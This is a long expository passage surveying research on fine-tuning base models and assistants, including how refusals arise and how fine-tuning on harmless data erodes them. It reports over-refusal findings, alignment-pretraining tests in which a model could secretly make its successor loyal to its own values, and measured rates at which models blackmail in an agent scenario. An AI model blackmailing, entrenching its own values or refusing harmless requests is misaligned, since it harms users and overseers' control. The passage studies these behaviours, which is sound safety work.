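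*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes very small models that learn language only from chat. They are pretrained on about 1.5 billion tokens of dialogue, with special tokens marking the boundaries between turns. In this extreme case, the distinction between starting from a base model and starting from an assistant disappears, because the model is a base model only in the sense that fine-tuning comes later.

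The objection weakens any general claim that ordinary text teaches a model to converse. It applies less to Hewitt and colleagues' result, because they included OLMo-7B-Feb2024 to guard against this problem, and it performed nearly the same as Llama-2-7B. OLMo's pretraining text could still have contained people answering each other's questions. An and colleagues suggest that models learn the pattern from text like question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. Either way, the model learned it before fine-tuning began. Two base models of the same size may therefore need quite different amounts of help, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

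### Where style stops and skill starts

A different objection is that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are too loose to test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, read the hypothesis as a prediction that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance on a task, and found that they don't. They fine-tuned base models from three families on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

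$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

so each doubling of the data multiplied performance by about the same factor. When they sorted the mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions by type, errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as the data grew.

In a comparison that also bears on the win rates above, they trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand arithmetic problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the arithmetic version 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which answer was better, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the arithmetic version's 0.24 percent of the time, apparently favoring a chatty style over correctness.

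AlpacaEval relies on the same kind of judge, so a win rate of 43.3 percent is good evidence that a model has learned to reply like an assistant but weak evidence that its replies are correct.

### The hypothesis as the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to replace the loose words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, for someone who has a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that level:

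$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves school arithmetic problems written in plain English would presumably be very long without the model, but with it the program might be a few lines and a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise take a long program need only a short one given a pretrained model.

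Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. A program could contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a set of LoRA weights, all of which counted toward its length in bits. Their three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of problems on a test of school arithmetic. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. All three models needed programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach their best results on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions.

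These checkpoints come from the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, that is before mid-training adds instruction data, so the result does not depend on that data. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, while the post-trained assistant version needed little more than a kilobyte. Part of that drop may be because the post-training data included the training sets for both arithmetic and instruction following.

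This version of the hypothesis can accommodate the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may be enough for good performance while the last few points take far more information, and under this definition any claim must specify the performance level. But the hypothesis can no longer be judged simply true or false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial, and they report a curve of length against performance. They also don't count the work of finding the program, so a short program may still take a lot of work to find.

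### Changing only the output layer

Another approach is to ask where in the model the change has to happen. A language model turns the text so far, $x$, into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and multiplies it by a final matrix $W$ to score each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, left everything before that matrix as it was in the base model and trained only an addition to it, so the scores became

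$$(W + \Delta W)\, f(x)$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to match the probabilities of Meta's assistant as closely as possible. They reasoned that such a change can alter which words the model picks but not how it processes the text.

| Llama 2 version | Arithmetic solved | Truthful and informative answers | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
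| 7B assistant | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B assistant | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the assistant's measured gain in safety. Chen and colleagues calculated that it recovered 58 percent of the gain in arithmetic and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. In one example of the remaining gap in arithmetic, the modified base model was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It laid out the calculation step by step, as the assistant did, and got each subtotal right, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694, which the assistant answered correctly.

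Safety behaviour that a change to the last layer can supply may also be easy for later training to displace. But such a change is not necessarily small or easy to make. In the 7B model the output matrix has about 131 million entries, and Chen and colleagues trained it to copy an assistant that already existed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is evidence about where in a model a change in behaviour can be made, but not about how few demonstrations would produce one.

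### What still takes examples

Little is needed to make a base model answer a request instead of continuing it. A list of replies, a narrow task or three fixed rules can each do it. It is less clear what a model needs to end a reply properly. The most useful of the three rules favours the end-of-text token, but it ends a reply because of its length, whether or not the answer is complete. None of these experiments isolates how many examples a model needs to learn to stop at the right place.

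To answer follow-up requests well, a prompted base model needs examples with more than one round. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, adding more single exchanges to the prompt improved answers to first requests up to about 20 or 30 examples, but made answers to second requests worse than those of the base model with no examples. Extending the three URIAL exchanges to two rounds each raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on second requests from 5.31 to 6.44. Fine-tuning on single exchanges, by contrast, improved answers to second requests too, and they kept improving up to the full 4,000 examples.

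Training a base model on requests paired with replies, rather than on replies alone, helps it meet detailed requirements. An and colleagues used a test that breaks each request into separate conditions. Llama-3.1-8B met 77 percent of them after training on full pairs and 69 percent after training on replies alone. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the figures were 79 and 74 percent. One request asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on replies alone put the bracketed keywords before each question and separated them with commas.

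The kitchen firm's 2,000 pairs should therefore be more than enough to get a base model answering single questions. If customers often ask follow-up questions, it would help to include some longer conversations, and if replies must meet set conditions, the firm should keep each question paired with its reply in the training data. It should also expect the finished model to answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as tax and medicine, because training on narrow data seldom limits a model to that subject. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who adapts a model to one task to test it as thoroughly as they would a general-purpose chatbot.

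## Whether a base model that learns to converse also learns to refuse

If a base model learns from the kitchen firm's 2,000 pairs to answer almost any question, it may also answer a request for help with fraud. Whether it refuses depends on what it learned before the firm's training and how much of that it retains.

### Refusals in untuned base models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models already react differently to harmful and harmless requests, though it also states the usual view that base models don't follow instructions and so don't refuse harmful ones. The study mainly examines assistants, whose refusals depend on one direction among the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. When the researchers ran four base models on harmful requests, the activations lined up with that direction, and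 on harmless requests they mostly did not. The matching assistants showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that safety training connects this existing signal to refusals rather than building it from scratch.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, found that some base models already act on the signal. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, with labels marking the user's and the assistant's turns. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". By that count, the base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, against 90 percent for the assistants made from them. Both groups refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. When the researchers added the refusal direction to the base models' activations,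 the refusal rate on harmful requests rose above 88 percent.

The speaker labels may explain why the two studies disagree. They make the model predict what an assistant would write next, and an assistant would often turn down a criminal request. Without labels, a harmful request is just text to continue, with no speaker who could refuse it. One commenter on the post said a base model would probably predict a less scrupulous reply from a "henchman". Hewitt and colleagues had also seen base models refuse requests.

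Counting phrases can't distinguish a principled refusal from a confused one. LLaMA 1 often refused by claiming it did not understand the request or could not help, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal". Sometimes it just repeated the request. Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With a short introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, again with many incompetent refusals.

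*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, a major West African language. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote Hausa too poorly to produce much harmful or helpful content. It refused all 500 harmful prompts in the test, but a judge model rated 96.2 percent of those refusals as low quality and 0.4 percent as high quality. It was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of harmless prompts.

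### Where the refusals come from

The simplest explanation is that newer base models were trained on ChatGPT's refusals, which spread across the web after its release in November 2022. Developers' choices may also matter. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data includes instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and they suspect the same of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which leaves fewer examples of anyone complying with a harmful request.

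LLaMA 1 doesn't fit these explanations well. Its data predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of Vicuna, an assistant made from it, and they did not seem to depend on a single direction. One participant in the discussion guessed that people online very often say they can't help because they don't know how. That would explain refusals that claim inability, but not why base models refused harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones.

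In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) link different kinds of refusal to different kinds of training text. They gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the first few tokens of a reply to each of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, and let it write the rest. After one opening, the model refused safe requests along with unsafe ones, even a question about stopping a Python process. After another, it refused nearly as selectively as Olmo's own assistants and gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of the unsafe requests. Changing that opening's spacing and punctuation raised the figure to 42.4 percent.

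The model's activations resembled those on refusals in the training data after the indiscriminate opening, and those on step-by-step reasoning after the selective one. This is only a loose correlation, because the version that led to harmful answers also moved the activations toward reasoning text.

Wang and colleagues have causal evidence for mathematics. They replaced a word that often opens worked reasoning with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data and retrained the model. When they started its replies with "Chicken", it scored 37.2 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 2.4 percent for the model trained on the original data. They report no similar experiment for refusals, but it would be surprising if refusals worked entirely differently.

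An untuned base model can respond to a harmful request in several ways, and a few tokens of context may determine which one. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful replies influences the model much more than a few tokens do.

### Harmless demonstrations on their own

LIMA comes close to testing whether a base model learns to refuse from harmless demonstrations alone, but 13 of its 1,000 training examples reject harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues judged 80 percent of the model's answers to 30 sensitive prompts safe. Ten of those prompts had malicious intent, and six of them got a safe answer. The model refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the bad intent was only implied. The sample is tiny, but four unsafe answers to ten malicious prompts is a poor result for a model trained on at least some safety examples.

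In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B without safety examples. This is the same base model that refused about half of harmful requests in the LessWrong post. They used LoRA and made four passes through 20,000 demonstrations from Alpaca, a general set of instructions with replies generated by another language model. They then read the trained model's first 50 replies to a list of malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe.

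This result and the LessWrong result together suggest that learning to answer ordinary requests removed most of the base model's refusals. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests and counted different things. But a drop in refusals makes sense if the base model often refused by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help, since training on 20,000 competent answers would remove those responses.

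Demonstrations can also teach refusals unintentionally. Vicuna started from LLaMA too, but it was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on such conversations inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. Guanaco, which was trained on part of the Open Assistant dataset, gave unsafe answers to only 24 of the 50 instructions, probably because that dataset contains some safety examples, which a kitchen help desk's records are unlikely to include.

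### A few hundred safety demonstrations

Bianchi and colleagues then added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to the same 20,000. They started from questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful replies from a model, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They reviewed the replies by hand.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Results were similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. The team measured harmfulness mainly with a model trained on human ratings, and some of the questions behind those ratings also appeared in the safety examples. This overlap could be a concern, although the test requests came from elsewhere and scores from OpenAI's content moderation tool followed the same pattern.

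The added examples did little or no damage to general ability. LLaMA 7B scored 77.1 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, with 2,000 of them and 77.2 percent without any. On AlpacaEval, it won 33 percent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model with the added examples and 30 percent without them, a difference within the margin of error.

The safety examples made the model overcautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues tested 50 of these, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half as unsafe. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind. If a model sees alarming words only in requests that are refused, it has no examples from which to learn when those words are harmless.

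Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that training on refusal statements leads models to rely on superficial cues in the request, which contributes to over-refusal. Training only on the rationale, the part of the reply that explains the problem, reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. So part of the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw may come from how GPT-3.5 Turbo worded its replies, many of which probably opened with a stock apology.

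The wording of the requests matters too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. An equal mix of the two worked better than questions alone.

The models showed a similar gap between the opinions they gave and the instructions they followed. Even the model with no safety data generally gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still write an argument for one when told to. Anyone who checks a new model by asking for its opinions could easily conclude that it is safer than it is.

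### Alignment before post-training

Safety demonstrations come late, after the base model has formed its expectations about how an assistant behaves. Some researchers try to change those expectations earlier. Their goal is usually broader than getting the model to refuse harmful requests, and includes keeping it from deceiving people, seeking power or resisting shutdown.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. The first version trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each test question described a scenario and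 offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI system with goals of its own. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The team wrote synthetic documents to match the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
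|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four versions then went through the same post-training, using Olmo 3's demonstrations and preference data. On the first set of questions, with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model trained with documents about good behaviour did so 9 percent of the time.

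However, post-training made the best model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which covers misuse such as toxic or dangerous content but not deception or power-seeking. Oddly, the model whose training data included documents about bad behaviour ended up better aligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. This may be because post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model has learned to represent clearly.

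The documents can be added late in pretraining. In a separate comparison after post-training, the rate was 13.2 percent with documents throughout pretraining and 15.2 percent with documents only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, which used about a tenth of the synthetic text. Average scores on capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The models were small, and the team trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning.

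OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up on this with larger models and far more reinforcement learning. The differences lasted in multiple-choice tests and various chat settings, but did not carry over consistently to tasks where the model acts as an agent.

Anthropic has proposed a related stage called model spec midtraining, in which a base model trains on documents that discuss the intended values and the reasons for them before it trains on demonstrations. The argument is that the same demonstrations can teach different lessons. A model could learn a principle from a hundred refusals, or just a list of forbidden topics, and documents about the principle might determine which it learns.

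### How post-training wears it down

The clearest sign of erosion comes from a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super. Desiree Cho and colleagues mid-trained it on equal parts of ordinary pretraining text and "constitutional" documents, which set out the values they wanted it to have. They mid-trained a control version on the ordinary text alone. They then trained both versions on demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. One test put the models in a scenario where an AI agent could blackmail someone.

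Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, 2026) repeated the test on the released models, with 400 samples from each. The first row below shows what Cho and colleagues reported, and the other two show what Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues measured.

| Stage | Constitutional documents | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before demonstrations | 0% | 19% |
| After demonstrations | 31.5% | 37% |
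| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

Before the demonstrations, the documents had eliminated blackmail. Afterwards, the model blackmailed in nearly a third of samples, and its advantage over the control had shrunk from 19 points to 5.5. With 400 samples each, the 5.5-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning is more than three times its standard error and almost certainly real. The documents kept some effect, but much less than the first row suggests.

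The control's rate also rose, from 19 to 45 percent, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. Post-training may have made both models better at carrying out plans, and a model that hasn't yet learned to act as an agent may fail to blackmail anyone because it lacks the skill. Also, one team took the measurements before the demonstrations and another took those after. Comparing the model with the control within each row avoids most of these problems, and the advantage shrank by that comparison.

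Nutter and colleagues also tried grafting, in which they added the weight update from training on the constitutional documents to the control model after it had been trained on demonstrations. The control's blackmail rate fell to 1.2 percent. This supports the idea that the order of training matters and that demonstrations weaken the effects of earlier training.

The kind of post-training also matters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) mid-trained versions of Gemma 4 on different documents, including one set about a charter of values, then gave them a task in which the charter conflicted with profit. After training on demonstrations, the versions behaved very differently from one another. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they all mostly chose profit, and the charter made a difference of only about 8 percent. When trained with written reasoning, the model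 often discussed the charter and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still chose profit.

Tice and colleagues found a lasting effect and Nutter and colleagues found a heavily eroded one, but they used quite different tests. In the first, a model chose between two described actions, much as the synthetic documents had described them. In the second, the model had to act in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI's results fit the same pattern, with the effect holding up in chat and multiple-choice tests but less reliably when the model acted as an agent. Alignment learned before post-training seems to last best where the test resembles the documents.

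The demonstrations in these experiments were ordinary post-training data, used to teach a model to converse and follow instructions, and were not intended to weaken its alignment. A firm that picks a base model because its developer worked on alignment during mid-training therefore can't assume that the benefit will survive the firm's own fine-tuning.

### What the firm's pairs need

The firm would have to add safety demonstrations to its 2,000 pairs, but it isn't obvious how many. Bianchi and colleagues tested only one amount of general data, so their results don't show whether the effect depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the total. If the share matters, the firm needs 50 to 100 examples, equivalent to 500 to 1,000 in 20,000. If the number matters, it needs the full 500 to 1,000, which would be a fifth to a third of its training data.

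How many safety examples risk causing over-refusal depends on whether their share or their number matters. If the share matters, as few as 200 would match the proportion that made LLaMA 7B mishandle more than half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The firm could start with about 100 and add more only if the model still answers too many harmful requests. LIMA's 13 look like too few in either case.

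The content of the examples probably matters as much as their number. The harmful requests should cover subjects well outside kitchens and include both questions and instructions. The replies should explain the problem instead of relying on a stock apology. The firm also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Many of these come up in its own trade, such as how to kill mould on a chopping board or which knife is best for butchering a chicken. Most of these examples would be worth adding even if the firm started from the assistant.

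The finished model should then be tested on harmful instructions and on harmless requests that resemble them, none of which appeared in the training data. If the test included only harmful instructions, a model that refuses everything, even harmless requests, would get a perfect score.

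## How much safety an assistant loses when fine-tuned on harmless data

If the kitchen firm starts from the assistant, it gets a model that already refuses harmful requests, without having to write any refusal examples. It still has to find out how often the model refuses after training on 2,000 pairs about pans and ovens. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2023, usually by giving an assistant the same harmful requests before and after training it on harmless data. Early studies all found a loss of safety. Later results range from very large losses to none, and some models became safer.

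### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues produced the first systematic results, using their 330 requests in 11 categories and GPT-4 as the judge. They trained two assistants, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch (one full pass over the data). They updated all of Llama's weights, following Meta's recommended settings, but had to train GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let them choose only the number of epochs.

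Their three datasets were Alpaca, a similar general collection called Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct. LLaVA-Instruct teaches a model to answer questions about pictures, so they connected Llama to an image encoder for it. The starting rates below differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which they kept the same throughout.

| Assistant | Training data | Unsafe-answer rate before | After one epoch |
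|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama's answers to 53 of 330 requests, or about 16 percent, got the worst rating, up from one before. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. The assistant was still far from helping with everything, since about five in six of its answers did not get the worst rating. Removing refusals on purpose is even easier and can eliminate many more of them.

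Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more unsafe answers, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples per step. Meta recommended a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128. Qi and colleagues also tried a learning rate of 0.00005 with batches of 16, 32 and 64. Smaller batches also mean more steps, since one epoch in batches of 16 takes eight times as many as in batches of 128.

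Models fine-tuned on harmless data lost more safety on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other categories, in all the cases that Qi and colleagues broke down by category. They suspect that either the original safety training or the pretraining data covered some categories better than others.

### Narrow tasks and customer messages

Alpaca and Dolly train a model to follow all sorts of instructions, which might make it more likely to follow harmful ones. A company's own data is usually narrower. Earlier work had concluded that people who train an assistant on one well-defined task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident.

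Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, challenge that conclusion. They used LoRA to fine-tune three assistants on seven tasks, with about 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task and learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate made the loss of safety substantially larger in all three models and on most tasks. It also generally gave better task results, so a developer who picks the rate with the best task score may well pick the one that reduces safety more.

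The table shows unsafe-answer rates after one epoch at the higher learning rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Training task | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 15.5% | 21.1% | 84.3% |
| Sentence completion | 21.4% | 20.5% | 75.6% |
| Common-sense reasoning | 16.5% | 21.1% | 77.1% |
| Medical questions | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |
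| Writing code | 28.5% | 20.7% | 81.9% |
| English-to-Chinese translation | 14.0% | 16.9% | 67.5% |

School arithmetic was the worst of the seven tasks for Llama and the best for Qwen, so a dataset should be labeled safe or unsafe only for a specific model. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 12.8 percent for Llama, 9.5 percent for Qwen and 65.5 percent for Mistral. These rates cover only one of the three sets of requests, so subtracting them from those in the table would not give the size of the loss. They do show that Mistral started out weak, and it lost a lot of safety even at the lower learning rate.

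In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of messages from booking support, the closest match to the kitchen firm's data. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6 percent to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal data. The models were not especially cautious before fine-tuning, but so large a drop is still surprising after training on booking enquiries.

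A developer may not notice the loss in ordinary testing. *SafeTune* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The assistant's score on medical exam questions stayed the same, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent, and it began answering questions about how to make illegal substances.

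### An average near zero

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, found much less safety loss overall in a much larger experiment. They fine-tuned four assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters using LoRA, IA³, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, all of which keep the original weights frozen. IA³ learns vectors that scale some of the values the model computes internally. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn artificial tokens that go before the user's text.

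The team trained on samples of about 20,800 examples from two popular conversation datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. They tested the models on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, but used Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier of safe and unsafe text, to judge the answers. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

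That average combines large changes in both directions. LoRA and IA³ usually preserved safety or slightly improved it, while P-Tuning reduced it on average in all 11 categories. Of the four assistants, only Google's Gemma lost a significant amount of safety overall. Llama barely changed and Qwen improved a little. Mistral often improved with LoRA and IA³ but dropped sharply with P-Tuning. Before fine-tuning, Mistral had given safe answers to only 55 percent of the requests, against 84 to 94 percent for the others, so it had the most room to improve.

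LoRA often improved Mistral's safety here but reduced it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different versions of the model, but the difference in training data may matter more. ChatGPT generated the UltraChat conversations, and a model can learn to refuse from its replies, as Vicuna did, but not from solutions to arithmetic problems. In a smaller set of runs, Taraghi and colleagues trained the same four assistants on programming instructions, and safety fell significantly. But safety did not differ significantly between those runs and matching ones on conversations, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

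They also found that the learning rate had little consistent effect across values from 0.00002 to 0.001. Their finding conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps partly because they left out some models. Ten failed to produce valid output, mostly after training at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and data, and another 19 had become very poor at conversation. Excluding these models makes sense for measuring the safety of usable models, but it removes some of the cases where training had changed the model most.

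Even the pattern across subjects differed between the studies. Malware was among the categories that suffered most in Qi and colleagues' tests, but it was the only one that improved significantly in Taraghi and colleagues' tests. Taraghi and colleagues' four assistants had started out poorly on malware, giving safe answers to 67.5 percent of the requests on average. Child abuse and adult content, by contrast, were among their safest categories before training and had some of the steepest drops after it.

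### Models that people have already published

The results of experiments like these depend on the data and settings the researchers chose. Surveys of published models avoid that problem because they study models that other people fine-tuned for their own purposes. But outsiders often don't know what data a publisher trained on or whether it added safety examples.

Medical models have had the most attention. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in three-round Japanese conversations. It includes a fairly clean comparison between two II-Medical models and the Qwen3 assistants they were fine-tuned from. The 8-billion-parameter II-Medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for the original assistant. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. The larger model therefore lost more, 1.55 points compared with 1.10.

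*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also compares medical models with their originals, and its results are more mixed. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and the effect in Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit, though one might have hoped that data written by or for doctors would make a model more careful.

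In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used five sets of harmful requests to score the safety of small models from 0 to 100. The models came from the Hugging Face hub, where anyone can publish a fine-tuned version of an open model. On average, the eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points below Meta's assistant, while four models made from Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.7 points above the original.

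The Llama average is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning than it seems. The eight models include Meta's own base model, which scored 17.5 points lower, and a version whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals. The other six lost about 3.3 points on average, mostly because one lost 14.2. The remaining five lost about 1 point on average, and one of them was 6.2 points safer than the original.

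The Qwen average is also misleading because one model's safety score rose by 18.5 points, apparently because the model had become more reluctant to answer in general. Its score for accepting harmless requests fell by nearly 30 points. All four fine-tuned Qwen models refused more harmless requests than the original did, though one of them was trained on deliberately harmful data. Han and Takahashi found that general ability fell by more than 9 points on average in both families, a larger drop than in safety.

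In the broadest survey, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal models and some they trained themselves. Fine-tuning on harmless data often changed safety substantially, but in different directions, and the same model could improve on one safety test and get worse on another. They conclude that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how safe a fine-tuned version is.

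### Losses that fade with more training

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, think much of the confusion comes from arbitrary training settings. In practice, a developer tries several settings and keeps the version that does best on the task. They argue that safety researchers should test that version.

Researchers trained four assistants with LoRA on Alpaca and on four tasks with answers that a program can check. Each run lasted five epochs, and they repeated it with four LoRA configurations. After every epoch, they gave the model 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

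Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs, then less common. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer would probably keep the later, safer versions. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter assistant, which was the least safe at first, had become safer. Only the 1-billion-parameter Llama was less safe on average.

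The table shows the unsafe-answer rate of whichever version had the best task accuracy.

| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School arithmetic | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
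| True-or-false questions on a passage | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

None of the rates for the 8-billion-parameter models moved by more than 3 points, except in the multiple-choice row. Zhang and colleagues had trained a slightly older Llama of the same size on the same arithmetic problems at the same learning rate, used the same judge, and reported a rate of 31 percent. They used different harmful requests, which could account for some of the gap. They also stopped training after one epoch, as Qi and colleagues did in their main tests, and that may be close to when the damage is greatest.

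Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers, and their results cover only LoRA and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Treating extra epochs as a cure would be risky, especially since some of the recovery may depend on the judge's criteria.

### What the judges count

The high rates of unsafe replies for Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions are mostly a measurement error. Every training answer in that dataset was a single letter, and the models learned to answer almost everything that way, including harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. It also marked a reply of "FALSE" as unsafe when a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions gave it to a user who claimed to have murdered a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence.

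These models had lost the ability to write a normal answer, which is a serious fault but different from a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers too. If the perplexity is very high, the answers may be incoherent, and someone should read them before trusting the safety score.

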